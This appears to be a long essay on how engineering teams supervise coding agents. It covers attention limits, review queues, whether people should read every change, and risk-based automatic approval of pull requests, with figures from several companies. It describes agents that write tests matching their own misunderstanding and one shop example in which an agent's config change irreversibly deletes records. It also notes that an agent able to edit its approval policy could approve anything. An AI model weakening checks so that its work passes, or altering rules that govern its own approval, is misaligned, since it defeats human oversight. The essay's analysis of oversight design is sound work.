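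The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that no two robots need help at the same moment and that there is enough separate work for all of them. Olsen and Goodrich also expected attention per robot to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has more to search through and remember. Attention is hard to time directly because much of it is thinking, so Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure a robot's activity time and the fan-out, and uses the formula to calculate attention from them.

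Developers who run several coding agents report running closer to two at once than seven. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, though one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. By the formula, a developer who can manage three agents, each working alone for 30 minutes, spends about 15 minutes on each. All 14 described the coordination as a burden, and several had found agents stuck on a question that nobody had noticed.

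Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each session and highlights agents waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers used it on one small project and worked without it on another, in varying order. They had 20 minutes and six tasks each time. With the dashboard they completed an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and their throughput, in tasks per minute, was 63% higher. The average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25. The developers' sense of control and their sense of success in redirecting an agent did not improve significantly.

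The experiment left out pull requests, code review and merging, which usually take the most effort, yet people still peaked at about three agents. Fifteen of the 16 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so people with more practice might manage more. The dashboard reduced the work of tracking agents, but a developer still has to judge every finished change.

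### Where the attention goes

Developers seem to spend little attention watching agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, so the sample reflects one company more than the industry. These developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result. They talked most about review. They rarely read the agent's reasoning as it worked, perhaps because they had cut tasks into pieces small enough to check afterwards.

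When an agent runs unattended, the engineer neither plans the work with it nor watches it. The engineer has only the instructions someone wrote when setting up the automation and the finished change. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used joint planning to settle the many small decisions that an agent would otherwise make inconsistently, so with an unattended run the engineer encounters those decisions during review.

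The developers also said that after asking the agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to read the whole change again, because the agent might have altered other parts too. Suppose that in the earlier example the fix takes the agent 10 minutes and the second reading takes the engineer another 20. Unattended time rises to 40 minutes and attention to 45, so the fan-out drops to about 1.9. Some developers coped by treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or by judging the agent's plan instead of its work. Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts heuristics and note that they favour efficiency over perfection.

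A year later, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) included waiting as a stage of supervising agents. The researchers watched 19 developers use agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, correcting the agent with further prompts, fixing code by hand, and updating the written guidance that agents reuse. An older account of supervisory control, from research on aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, had no waiting stage. One developer said they might just watch YouTube during the wait, but others used it to plan another agent's task, which is how fan-out rises above one.

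Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, with 12,912 comments, from the three months to mid-August 2026. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 (a third) concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. The counts measure what people discuss, which may not match how they spend their time, and the researchers had picked threads with a lot of discussion of supervision. Still, the pattern agrees with the interviews from the year before.

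The developers on Reddit had to keep the agent to what they had asked for, hold the code to standards beyond "it works", and keep understanding a product they were no longer writing. They saved effort by planning more thoroughly, having other agents do some of the supervising, and writing repeated corrections into files that every agent reads. Thorough planning lets an agent work alone for longer, and some developers said their agents now ran for days, but it takes attention at the start. The other two methods suit event-triggered work better because the team sets them up once and they apply to every run.

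### When changes arrive on their own schedule

Fan-out describes an engineer who starts the next task when there is time for it. With three agents busy and no attention to spare, this engineer simply doesn't start a fourth. Events have no such brake. Bug reports and alerts keep arriving while the reviewer is behind, and each can produce another pull request. The better model is then a queue, and the simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

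average time = 1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

Consider a reviewer who can handle four changes an hour, or one every 15 minutes.

| Changes arriving per hour | Average time until the review is finished | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | half an hour | 1 |
| 3.5 | 2 hours | 7 |
| 3.9 | 10 hours | 39 |

In the last row, the reviewer is still free about 2.5% of the time. The delay occurs because changes sometimes arrive in bunches and some reviews run long, and a reviewer with so little spare time takes a very long time to catch up.

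The formula assumes a single reviewer who does nothing else, takes changes in order of arrival and keeps up the same average speed however long the queue is. It also assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and so vary widely around their average, and that nobody abandons a change. The figures describe a queue that has been running long enough to settle. If changes arrive as fast as the reviewer can review them, or faster, the queue grows without limit.

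Real teams differ from these assumptions in ways that can shorten or lengthen the delay. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the waiting part of the delay would halve. A timer that starts ten agents at 02:00 lengthens the wait, because their pull requests arrive together. Office hours matter even more. At two changes an hour, a comfortable rate in the table, agents that work around the clock produce 48 changes a day, but a reviewer who works eight hours can handle only 32.

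When a reviewer is near capacity, a small increase in pull requests makes the wait for review much longer. Anthropic says that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though that may partly reflect who chooses auto mode. If a reviewer did receive 25% more pull requests, 3.75 an hour instead of 3, the average delay would rise from one hour to four. People would then lose some of the time they save on permission prompts to waiting for review.

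A team can shorten the queue by making arrivals depend on the backlog, for example with GitHub's setting that skips a run while an earlier pull request is still open. The reviewer can also read faster. At 3.9 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from 15 minutes to 10 reduces the average delay from ten hours to just under half an hour. Review standards can slip this way without anyone deciding to lower them, and the incentive to skim is strongest when the queue is longest.

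### Finding someone to read the change

The queue formula also assumes that somebody takes the next change as soon as they are free. Nobody may do this for an agent's pull request, because no colleague is waiting for it and no author is chasing reviewers. Sentry, which makes an error-tracking service, had this problem with its debugging agent, Seer. Seer finds the cause of an error, plans a fix and opens a pull request. A Slack channel announced each pull request, but Sentry's engineers still had to go through the announcements and work out who should review what.

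Sentry responded by adding a second agent, a Claude Code scheduled task. Sentry says it runs every hour, but the prompt it published sets the interval at four hours. The task looks in the Slack channel for recent pull requests that nobody has acted on and asks Seer who should review each one. Seer searches the code's history for the person who has worked most closely with the faulty part. If the pull request is still open, the task tags that person in the Slack thread and asks them to merge or close it, leave a line of feedback and say whether this was a good use of Seer.

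Sentry spent a couple of weeks adjusting the details. The agent must not post the same request twice, tag anyone on weekends, or remind reviewers right after assigning them. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, the agent automates the choice of what to look at next. It may also shorten the time needed to understand the situation, since the chosen reviewer already knows the code.

The workflow started in mid-July. In Sentry's early figures, the rate at which engineers acted on these pull requests rose about 21%, and responses within 48 hours rose about 13%. Sentry, which sells Seer, gave no starting rates, so the 21% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 24% or from 60% to 73%.

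Closures without a merge also rose, by about 12.5%. Sentry found that these were mostly duplicates of fixes in other pull requests, and cases where the engineer wanted a more thorough fix. The company considers both outcomes evidence that the workflow is working, since an engineer had at least reached a decision. But an engineer who closes a duplicate has spent time reading it, and a check for existing fixes before Seer opened the pull request would have kept it out of the queue.

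## The case for having a person read every change

Sentry dealt with unread pull requests by finding people to read them. Engineers who want a person to read every change would also start fewer agents, so that no change waits long to be read or merges unread.

Willison's *Anti-patterns*, a chapter of an online guide to working with coding agents, gives the basic rule: "Don't file pull requests with code you haven't reviewed yourself." Colleagues could have prompted an agent themselves, so a developer who passes on unread code leaves them the real work of reviewing it. McQuaid (2026), a longtime maintainer of the package manager Homebrew, repeated the rule in March but made one exception for coworkers, who may sometimes skip the review, for example on a one-time script, if they explain how they tested the code.

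An agent started by an event breaks this rule by default, because nobody reads its code before the pull request reaches the reviewer.

### What projects require

SQLite, a database engine built into most phones, has a stricter policy. In May its developers published a file of instructions for coding agents, and Willison quoted the line that SQLite "does not accept agentic code". The developers will read a concise pull request as a proof of concept, then write the change themselves.

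The maintainers of Pi, an open-source coding agent created by Mario Zechner, accept code written with agents but want a person behind each contribution. A script closes each newcomer's first pull request with a comment asking for a short issue in the contributor's own words. Once a maintainer approves the issue, the contributor's later pull requests stay open. Zechner said in a 2026 talk, *Building pi in a World of Slop*, that automated agents generally don't return to read the comment. According to shenxianpeng, who wrote about Pi's rules, the project also closes any pull request whose author cannot explain what it does.

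Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, works on Pi at Earendil, the company that now owns Pi. In *Building Pi With Pi* (2026), he counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders over 90 days. The script closed 2,504 of them. Maintainers eventually merged 60 of the 714 pull requests the script had closed, about 8%. At 20 minutes each, reading all 714 would have taken 238 hours, or more than two and a half hours a day. Some of the other 654 may have been good, since contributors can give up at the extra step.

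Public projects on GitHub also moved towards human review for a time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to nearly 14%, the usual rate for changes that people write. But in about 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, and no developer starts an event-triggered run.

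The best-known advocates of reading every change make exceptions. Zechner insists on reading every line of critical code, but not of a disposable tool. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Ronacher was happy to let agents work unsupervised on performance experiments, security scans and translations of programs into other languages, but objected to this for code that has to last. In *I Refuse to Let the Loop Ship My Code*, a response to that essay, Julio keeps a person at the approval step.

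Willison has moved further from the rule. In October 2025 he suspected that knowing when not to review every line closely was becoming a key skill, and found this "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). By August 2026 he wrote that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change" (Willison, 2026). In September, though, he still wanted two people to work on the security fixes for Datasette, his data-publishing tool. For most of the problems, he or his colleague Alex Garcia wrote a test that exposed the fault, and the other wrote the fix.

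### Somebody has to answer for the change

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) argued that because he believed machines cannot be accountable, the people who ship software have to answer for it, which requires understanding it. "I too am the bottleneck now," he wrote, adding that he always had been.

Suppose the shop overcharges a customer, who then asks what happened. An engineer who read the faulty change can explain the mistake and look for others like it, but one who approved it unread can only report that the checks passed. The name on the pull request may not help, since it can belong to a colleague who was asleep when the agent opened it. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." Another thought reviews improve when a team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

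The argument is weakest where it moves from someone being responsible for a change to someone having to read it. Ronacher noted that when weaving moved into factories, the individual weaver stopped being responsible for a bad piece of cloth, and the factory replaced it. A software company could likewise take responsibility for its product through refunds and quick repairs, whether or not anyone had read the faulty line of code. Ronacher accepts that accountability might move upwards in this way, but cannot see how it would happen. The comparison fits a shop's wrong discount better than a leak of its customers' addresses, which the shop cannot undo.

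### The team has to understand its own code

In *The Tower Keeps Rising* (2026), Ronacher wrote that when he wanted to change a colleague's storage code, he used to have to read it and ask questions, and both of them found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. With agents, one developer can add a login method, another a cache, and a third can rebuild the database, without any of them talking. Each change may be reasonable, but the developers can lose their shared understanding of the system. Nothing fails immediately when this happens, so the team can keep building for a long time before anyone notices.

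Willison described something similar after using prompts to generate whole features without reading their code. The features worked surprisingly well, but he got lost in his own projects. The exe.dev blog, which quoted him, added that old code reviews had been better for learning how to run a system than its polished commit history. The reviews recorded changes of direction and the concerns that reviewers took seriously.

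The understanding people gain from reading changes matters most when the agents fail. If an agent's fix at 03:00 is wrong and nobody has been reading the changes, the engineer on duty has to find the fault in unfamiliar code. Ronacher also worries that higher prices or trade restrictions could cut a team off from the models that maintain its code.

In September, Ronacher let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose its own methods while it worked for 35 hours on a modified version of the Python language. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that the model used about 4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and delivered nothing of value. The code passed unexplained numbers between modules, and the main program had begun to rely on a function written mainly for tests. One ambitious weekend experiment is poor evidence about small bug fixes, but it does show the kind of drift that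 someone reading the changes every day could have stopped early.

However, reading is probably not the best way to understand a system. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, advised developers to write the architecture and the interfaces by hand, because writing teaches them how the system fits together. When one reviewer reads a change, the rest of the team learns nothing unless the reviewer discusses it with them.

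### A change can solve the wrong problem

An agent that misunderstands the problem will write tests that match its misunderstanding, so CI will not reveal the mistake. Ronacher gives the example of the log that Pi saves for each session. If a malformed log crashes the program that reads it, an agent will often make that program accept malformed logs, add a fallback and write a test for the new behaviour. The tests pass, but the right fix is almost always to stop Pi from writing malformed logs, and seeing that requires knowing how the whole system should work.

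The shop's agent did much the same at 03:00 when it made checkout tolerate deleted discount codes. A reviewer who knows the shop might ask why the clean-up job deletes codes that are still in customers' baskets, and change the job instead.

The event can also point an agent at the wrong problem. Ronacher complained that many bug reports now contain an agent's confident but mistaken diagnosis. When he gives Pi such a report, Pi treats the diagnosis as evidence and follows it. Pi's saved prompt for bug reports includes an instruction to ignore any analysis in the report, but this only partly works. If an automation started an agent on every new report, the agent could open a pull request based on a stranger's wrong diagnosis.

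But a person may not need to read code to notice any of this. In both examples, a two-line summary of the problem and the proposed fix would be enough, and Pi's requirement for a human-written issue puts that check before the code. The summary has to be accurate, though, and Willison warns that agents write convincing descriptions that also need checking.

### Letting reading time set the number of agents

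If a person reads every change, reading time limits how many changes the team can merge. Zechner accepts this consequence and tells developers to limit each day's generated code "in line with your ability to actually review the code".

Suppose a team has six reviewers who can each read carefully for 90 minutes a day, and an average change takes 20 minutes to read. Together they have 540 minutes a day, enough for 27 changes. If the team opens 40 pull requests a day, its backlog grows by 13 a day, or 65 in a five-day week. If one change in three needs a second full reading, the reviewers can finish only about 20 a day.

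The team therefore has to start fewer agents. It should also aim below 27, because waiting times rise steeply when reviewers have no time to spare. Suppose engineers write 10 of the 40 pull requests and agents write the rest.

| Source | Pull requests now | Change to the process | Pull requests afterwards | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 10 | None | 10 | 200 minutes |
| Error alerts | 14 | Skip alerts for a fault that already has an open fix | 6 | 120 minutes |
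| Updates to outside libraries | 10 | Batch them into one pull request | 1 | 40 minutes |
| Bug reports | 6 | Start only when a person has labelled the report | 4 | 80 minutes |
| Total | 40 | | 21 | 440 minutes |

This leaves 100 minutes a day for second readings and emergencies. The batch of ten updates takes twice as long to read as an ordinary change, and one faulty update can delay the other nine.

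Filters and batches lower the average load, but a bad outage could still set off 60 different alerts in an hour, so the team also needs a cap. Before each run, a script counts the agents' open pull requests and starts nothing if there are already 11, which is roughly how many agent pull requests the reviewers can read in a day. The script should save the skipped event as an open issue so that a timer can start an agent on it later. The team would probably let a checkout failure bypass the cap, since customers cannot buy anything until someone fixes it.

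### Objections

Many changes hardly seem worth reading. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) quotes Willison saying in May that Claude Code will reliably write a simple web service that runs a database query, with tests. He no longer reviewed such code but felt guilty about using it in production. The programming blog threedots.tech describes often leaving generated presentation-layer code unread.

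Advocates can reply that trivial changes take little time to read. If half of the shop's 40 changes took 2 minutes each and the rest took 20, the day's reading would take 440 minutes, and the team would not need to cut anything. Zechner adds that small mistakes are harmless on their own, but agents make them so quickly that they compound. Still, every change has to wait for someone to open it. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample expected a rule covering every change to add delay and one covering only important changes to reduce it.

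A cap also leaves agents idle. That costs little, while unread pull requests go out of date until nobody can merge them. Agents can also do work that adds no code to read. Pi's developers run several at once to reproduce bugs, then go through the findings one by one. But idle agents leave some faults unfixed, and Ronacher expects some teams to out-build others through speed. Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes a day in September, according to figures that Willison quoted. At 20 minutes per change, reading them all would take 10,000 hours a day, or about 6,700 people each reading for 90 minutes. A company that insisted on reading everything would have to give up most of that output.

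The objection about tired readers is harder to answer. A reviewer who skims and clicks "approve" gives the team only the appearance of a check. Limiting reviewers to 90 minutes is meant to prevent this, and review agents can remove routine mistakes first. In *Four reviews before I see the code* (2026), a developer describes keeping each pull request as a draft until an outside review service has examined it and an agent has fixed the problems, which makes the person "the last gate, not the first". This answer depends on the team keeping the limit when deadlines are close. It also assumes that a rested reviewer catches enough problems to justify the wait, which would have to be shown with evidence.

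Zechner conceded in March that somebody might have made armies of agents work for a serious product, but he knew of no such case among his peers. A single success might not persuade him, because the damage he predicts takes time to appear. A fairer test would last at least a year. A team could let changes to a random half of its components merge on tests and agents' reviews alone, while people read every change to the other half. It would then compare faults, the time needed to add a feature, and the number of changes later removed as unnecessary. Engineers would also try to find planted faults in both halves without an agent's help. If the unread half did no worse, advocates of reading every change should give up the arguments about understanding and wrong purpose. The argument about accountability would remain until customers, insurers and courts accepted a company's responsibility for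 code that none of its staff had read.

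## The case for letting risk decide which changes a person reads

If people read every change, a spelling correction waits in the same queue as a rewrite of the payment code. Many companies now sort changes by risk instead. Agents approve the routine ones under written rules, and people read the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

The comparison behind this is easy to write down. Reading a change pays when

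chance of a fault × chance that the reader catches it × cost of the fault > cost of reading

Suppose 2% of the shop's changes contain a fault and a reader catches half of the faults. A fault in the payment code might take ten working days of refunds and repairs, or 4,800 minutes. Reading a change to that code then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 4,800 = 48 minutes on average and takes perhaps 20. A mistake on a help page might take 30 minutes to fix, so reading a change to the page saves 0.3 minutes on average and takes 2. Nobody knows in advance how long a fault will take to fix, and the systems below are mostly attempts to guess this from the change.

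### Why companies moved to it

In its announcement of Claude Ship, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic acknowledged that approving every change is "easy to keep up with when people write every line", but Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) argues that it is more useful to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it than whether a person read the code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It counts repairs to bad code as part of the time people spend on a change, so skipping a reading saves nothing if it leads to a longer repair.

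Cursor states the principle for an agent's single actions rather than for whole pull requests. It wants an agent to "move freely when the stakes are low" and slow down before a step with serious consequences.

Agents produce over 93% of the pull requests in the two main codebases at Intercom, which sells customer-service software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* states that "humans simply don't have the time or mental capacity" to review that volume properly. The company expected a growing queue to push reviewers into approving changes after a glance, and thought some other companies were already starting to do the same without noticing.

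Vercel, which hosts websites, found that pull requests in one of its large repositories took 29 hours on average to go from ready for review to merged. People had approved more than half without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. From this, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, concluded that most reviews protected very little. That goes a bit far, since a silent approval can also mean that a careful reader found nothing wrong. Their better argument is that review mixes agreeing on what to build with checking that it works, and that most changes to a mature product need only the checking, which an agent can do.

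### How an agent sorts the changes

Cursor calls its risk-rating automation "agentic codeowners". An agent rates each pull request when someone opens it and again after every push, so a wording fix that grows into something larger gets a new rating. The rating is based on the change's blast radius (how much else would break if it were wrong), its complexity and its effect on infrastructure. The agent approves low-risk changes and, for each of the others, chooses up to two reviewers who have contributed to that code before. Ma explains that it also summarises its decisions in Slack and logs them in a Notion database, so that people can audit them and adjust its instructions. Cursor has not published how many changes the agent approves or how often it is wrong.

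Vercel uses a language model, Google's Gemini, to label each change high or low risk from its changed lines, title and description. Authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk, while styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features that are still switched off count as low. The model has to quote the relevant lines and then give its reasoning before it writes the label, so that it bases the label on the code rather than on a reassuring title. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it labels the change low risk.

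Two rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always treated as high risk, and a person must always review code that has a designated code owner. Vercel also tuned the model to err towards "high", because an unnecessary review does less harm than risky code reaching the product unread. The model labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes. Each assessment costs about five cents.

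### Claude Ship and the policy file

Claude Ship gives reviewing, repairing and approving to separate agents. Code Review examines the change from several angles, checks its own findings and posts those that pass. PR Steward makes the repairs and works on conflicts with other people's merges. After each push, it leaves a comment explaining what it changed and how to undo it. It cannot approve or merge, so it never decides whether its own edits are good enough.

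Claude Approvals makes that decision by applying the policy file, which the team writes in plain language. The policy can rely on Code Review's findings or on classifiers that the team describes in its own words, such as "does this change affect what a customer pays?". Claude either approves the change or leaves it for a person. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026), GitHub's branch protection still controls the merge, but a change can reach the main code without a person touching it if the team has also turned on automatic merging.

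In observe-only mode, Claude Approvals reports the decisions it would have made and approves nothing. A team can compare these with its reviewers' decisions before letting the agent approve anything, though it still pays for each review if its policy relies on Code Review. The comparison is less useful if reviewers approve most changes without comment, because an agent that approves everything will nearly always agree with them. Vercel avoided this problem in its own silent trial by comparing the risk labels with its staff's separate assessment of risk. It spent about three weeks rewriting the prompt before it was satisfied.

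Spargo (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, reports that a team can choose whether the author of a change counts towards the human approvals its policy requires. This setting matters a lot for event-triggered work because a scheduled task in Claude Code opens pull requests under its creator's account. If the author counts, a change that needs one person's approval could apparently merge even if the creator was asleep when the agent wrote it and nobody else reviewed it.

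The team also has to protect the policy, since an agent that can edit the rules can approve anything. Anthropic's `/ship` command, which opens a pull request and works on it for up to seven days, will not commit pending edits to files that set rules, including Claude's instruction files and anything in the GitHub workflows folder. A developer has to commit those by hand (Osmani, 2026, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*).

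GitHub now offers something similar. According to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count towards the number that a repository requires, though the feature is off by default and a new push cancels the approval. Once somebody turns the feature on, a repository that requires one approval may no longer need a person to approve changes. In its training material, Anthropic has the team require a code owner's approval, which is safer than requiring only a number of approvals.

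### Anthropic's own risk groups

The Claude Code team's process is stricter than the phrase "an agent approves it" suggests. Before anyone considers approval, the change has to pass CI, a bug review and a separate security review, and any open finding blocks the merge. A classifier then reads the change and puts it in one of three groups, which @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, lists with examples:

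| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still require a person to read a change when the first has not, and changes to some parts of the code need a person regardless of either result. After the merge, Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new deployment), and customers get it in stages.

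The documentation fix that Claude Tag opened for a confused customer was about as low-risk as a change can be, but both Claude Approvals and a documentation reviewer signed off on it. Ordinary product changes, which presumably make up most of the team's work, still need one person to sign off.

### What happened when low-risk changes skipped review

Vercel ran the most informative trial. It decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) rose above three times their usual rate, or if its engineers turned against the system. The risk labels were hidden at first, then shown to engineers, who could dispute them with a click. An agent began approving low-risk changes only after both of these stages.

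Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, though with a sample that size the true revert rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Engineers chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed, and Vercel reverted two of those, or 0.39%. This suggests that review was preventing few reverts among low-risk changes. It does not show that skipping review is safer, because engineers probably requested review for the changes they were less sure of.

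The better evidence for this view comes from the risky changes. Reviewers' load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. The first review of a large, high-risk change came after 9 hours instead of about 25, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If that holds elsewhere, people use the time they save on styling to read risky code more closely.

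However, reviewers were about as likely as before to approve a high-risk change with little scrutiny (11.9%, down from 12.4%). The only rollback in the trial that involved an incident followed a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled the change high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Sorting changes by risk makes the remaining human reviews more important, and this one did not prevent the incident.

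Intercom's agent approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. Its sub-agents check, for example, whether the code matches its stated purpose, whether the logic is correct and whether the change is safe. Any engineer can still ask for a human review. Intercom brought in its auditors before expanding the system, and it labels and records every approval so that the auditors can trace it.

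The pilot covered a little over 100 changes with no reverts, which is weak evidence. If Intercom's changes had the 0.39% revert rate of Vercel's reviewed ones, a pilot of 100 would have no reverts about two times in three, whoever approved them. In the first four weeks of wider use, another 497 changes went from writing to release without a person. Intercom also reports that it reverts 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people. These rates compare changes by who wrote them, and people may well be writing the harder ones, so they are weak evidence about who should approve changes. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that the messaging company Customer.io had 500 AI-approved changes without an incident, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes.

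### A policy for the shop

Suppose the online shop writes this policy:

1. No person: documentation, wording, new tests and configuration edits of a few lines, provided that CI passes and the review agent has no open findings.
2. One person: everything that the other two levels leave out.
3. Two people, including the code owner: code for payments, discounts, customer accounts or personal data, and any change to this policy.

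If a change fits more than one level, the highest applies. Five pull requests then arrive:

| Change | Level | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the returns page | 1 | Nobody |
| Add a test for the product search | 1 | Nobody |
| Let customers sort search results by price | 2 | One engineer |
| Make checkout ignore deleted discount codes (the 03:00 fix) | 3 | The code owner and one other |
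| Change `keep_expired_codes_days` from 30 to 1 | 1 | Nobody |

One drawback of the policy is that the 03:00 fix requires waking two people. The shop could let one person undo a recent merge, so that the engineer on duty can restore the old code and leave the repair for the morning.

The last change is the dangerous one. An alert about slow discount lookups started an agent, which found the table of codes full of expired ones. It changed how long expired codes are kept from 30 days to one, making the table much smaller and the lookup faster. CI passes because the test database holds only a dozen codes and never runs the clean-up job. At 02:50 the real job deletes a month of expired codes. The shop's staff need those records to calculate refunds on discounted orders, so they can no longer do so for that month. Reverting the change restores the 30-day setting but does not recover the deleted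 codes.

The mistake in the policy is easy to make. cubic sells a review agent, and its *Auto-approval* documentation includes "small config edits" among the changes that may not need a human reviewer. Vercel's method might not help either, since the model's input would be a changed number and a description about speed. A person skimming the change could easily approve it too.

The shop can repair the policy by removing configuration edits from level 1 and adding two sentences. "A configuration edit takes the level of the code that uses the setting. If a revert could not undo the damage, the change is level 3." To apply the first sentence, the agent has to search the whole codebase for the setting, which is possible. Engineers at Intercom once assumed their agent was wrong to object to a one-line text edit, but it had followed the code and found that the new text contradicted a validation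 rule elsewhere. The shop can also give the settings file a code owner, a cruder safeguard that does not depend on an agent's search.

The policy saves less reading than it seems to. With the earlier mix of 2-minute and 20-minute changes, exempting all 20 of the 2-minute changes saves only 40 of the day's 440 minutes of reading. The policy is still useful because those 20 changes no longer wait for a reviewer. At Vercel, the median low-risk change merged in half an hour without review and in 2.3 hours with it. But a team that wants to run many more agents has to exempt some of the 20-minute changes too, so it will be under constant pressure to widen level 1.

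### What can go wrong with the sorting

The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, as the retention setting shows. Vercel and Intercom use size only to deny automatic approval to very large changes, which nobody can check well. Small changes still have to pass on other grounds. Anthropic includes system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives, in its medium group because an edit that looks like a change of wording can alter how the whole product behaves.

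A harder objection is that a language model also judges the risk. Vercel's model failed to give the "high" label to 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes. If 20 of a team's weekly changes were of those kinds, about three every two weeks would get the low-risk label. Some would be harmless, and rules about code owners would stop others. If one company's model does all the checking, every check may also miss the same problems. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) had a second model examine 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29.

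Advocates can answer that people misjudge risk too, and leave no explanation, whereas Cursor's and Vercel's systems record a reason, though this helps only if somebody checks it. The shop could have an engineer read two of its 20 exempted changes each day, chosen at random, and move a whole category up a risk level when a change in it turns out to have mattered. A team that doesn't trust the model to approve any changes can use its rating only to decide how much effort reviewers spend. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a review bot that recommends minimal, low, medium or high human effort for each pull request, while a person always signs off.

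Work can also arrive in pieces that each stay under the threshold. Intercom wants this up to a point. Its agent sends large changes back for engineers to break up, since small ones are easier to understand and undo. But pieces that are safe separately can be risky together. Vercel and Anthropic both treat code behind a switched-off flag as low risk, so an agent could build the shop a new payment method in a dozen pull requests that nobody reads, then turn it on with a thirteenth that changes one word. The policy should give that last change the risk level of everything behind the flag, and whoever approves it should read all thirteen. This postpones most of the reading rather than avoiding it, though the team may not have to read code that the agent later discarded.

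These policies also seem to depend on an engineer who wanted the change. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change is expected to watch it go live and is accountable for the result, even when an agent approved it. An unattended run has no such engineer. When an alert starts a low-risk change, nobody asked for it or read it, and perhaps nobody is watching when it reaches customers. The shop could treat every event-triggered change as one level riskier until it has a record of how such changes turn out. But agents write 30 of its 40 daily pull requests, so this would bring back most of the reading the policy was meant to remove.

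## The case for replacing human reading with tests and review agents

The shop could also leave the agents' 30 daily changes unread and put that effort into its tests and review agents. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes perhaps the fullest argument for this. It draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment.

### Three claims against human review

Monperrus claims that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. The purposes, taken from a 2013 study of Microsoft, are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. The claim depends on the premise that a system able to repair code can also judge it. On SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, the share that agents could resolve rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. The evidence on reviewing itself is more limited.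 It comes mainly from studies published in 2022 and 2023, in which models looked for the same kinds of defect as human reviewers and often wrote comparable comments. Today's models are far stronger, so Monperrus's claim about finding defects is probably closer to the truth than these studies can show.

Monperrus argues that an agent can provide the knowledge and awareness that teams get from review by explaining each change when it merges, but cites no studies of agents on this point. This is a weak spot, because the research that Monperrus uses against human reviewers found that they contributed mostly knowledge. Only 14% of the 570 review comments that the Microsoft researchers classified were about defects, as Osmani (2026) points out in *The Code Nobody Reads*. Explanations also help only the people who read them. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose informal conversations and suggests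 replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

Monperrus also calls it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it, for two reasons. The first is that reading gives no real assurance. Agents write plausible, consistent code whose errors are hard to see in the changed lines, so reviewers approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The main evidence is a 2015 Microsoft paper, "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", which is too old to show how people review agents' code. Monperrus's own proposal also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, which would be useless if reading gave no assurance. A more defensible claim is that reading a few changes carefully helps, but hurrying through many does not.

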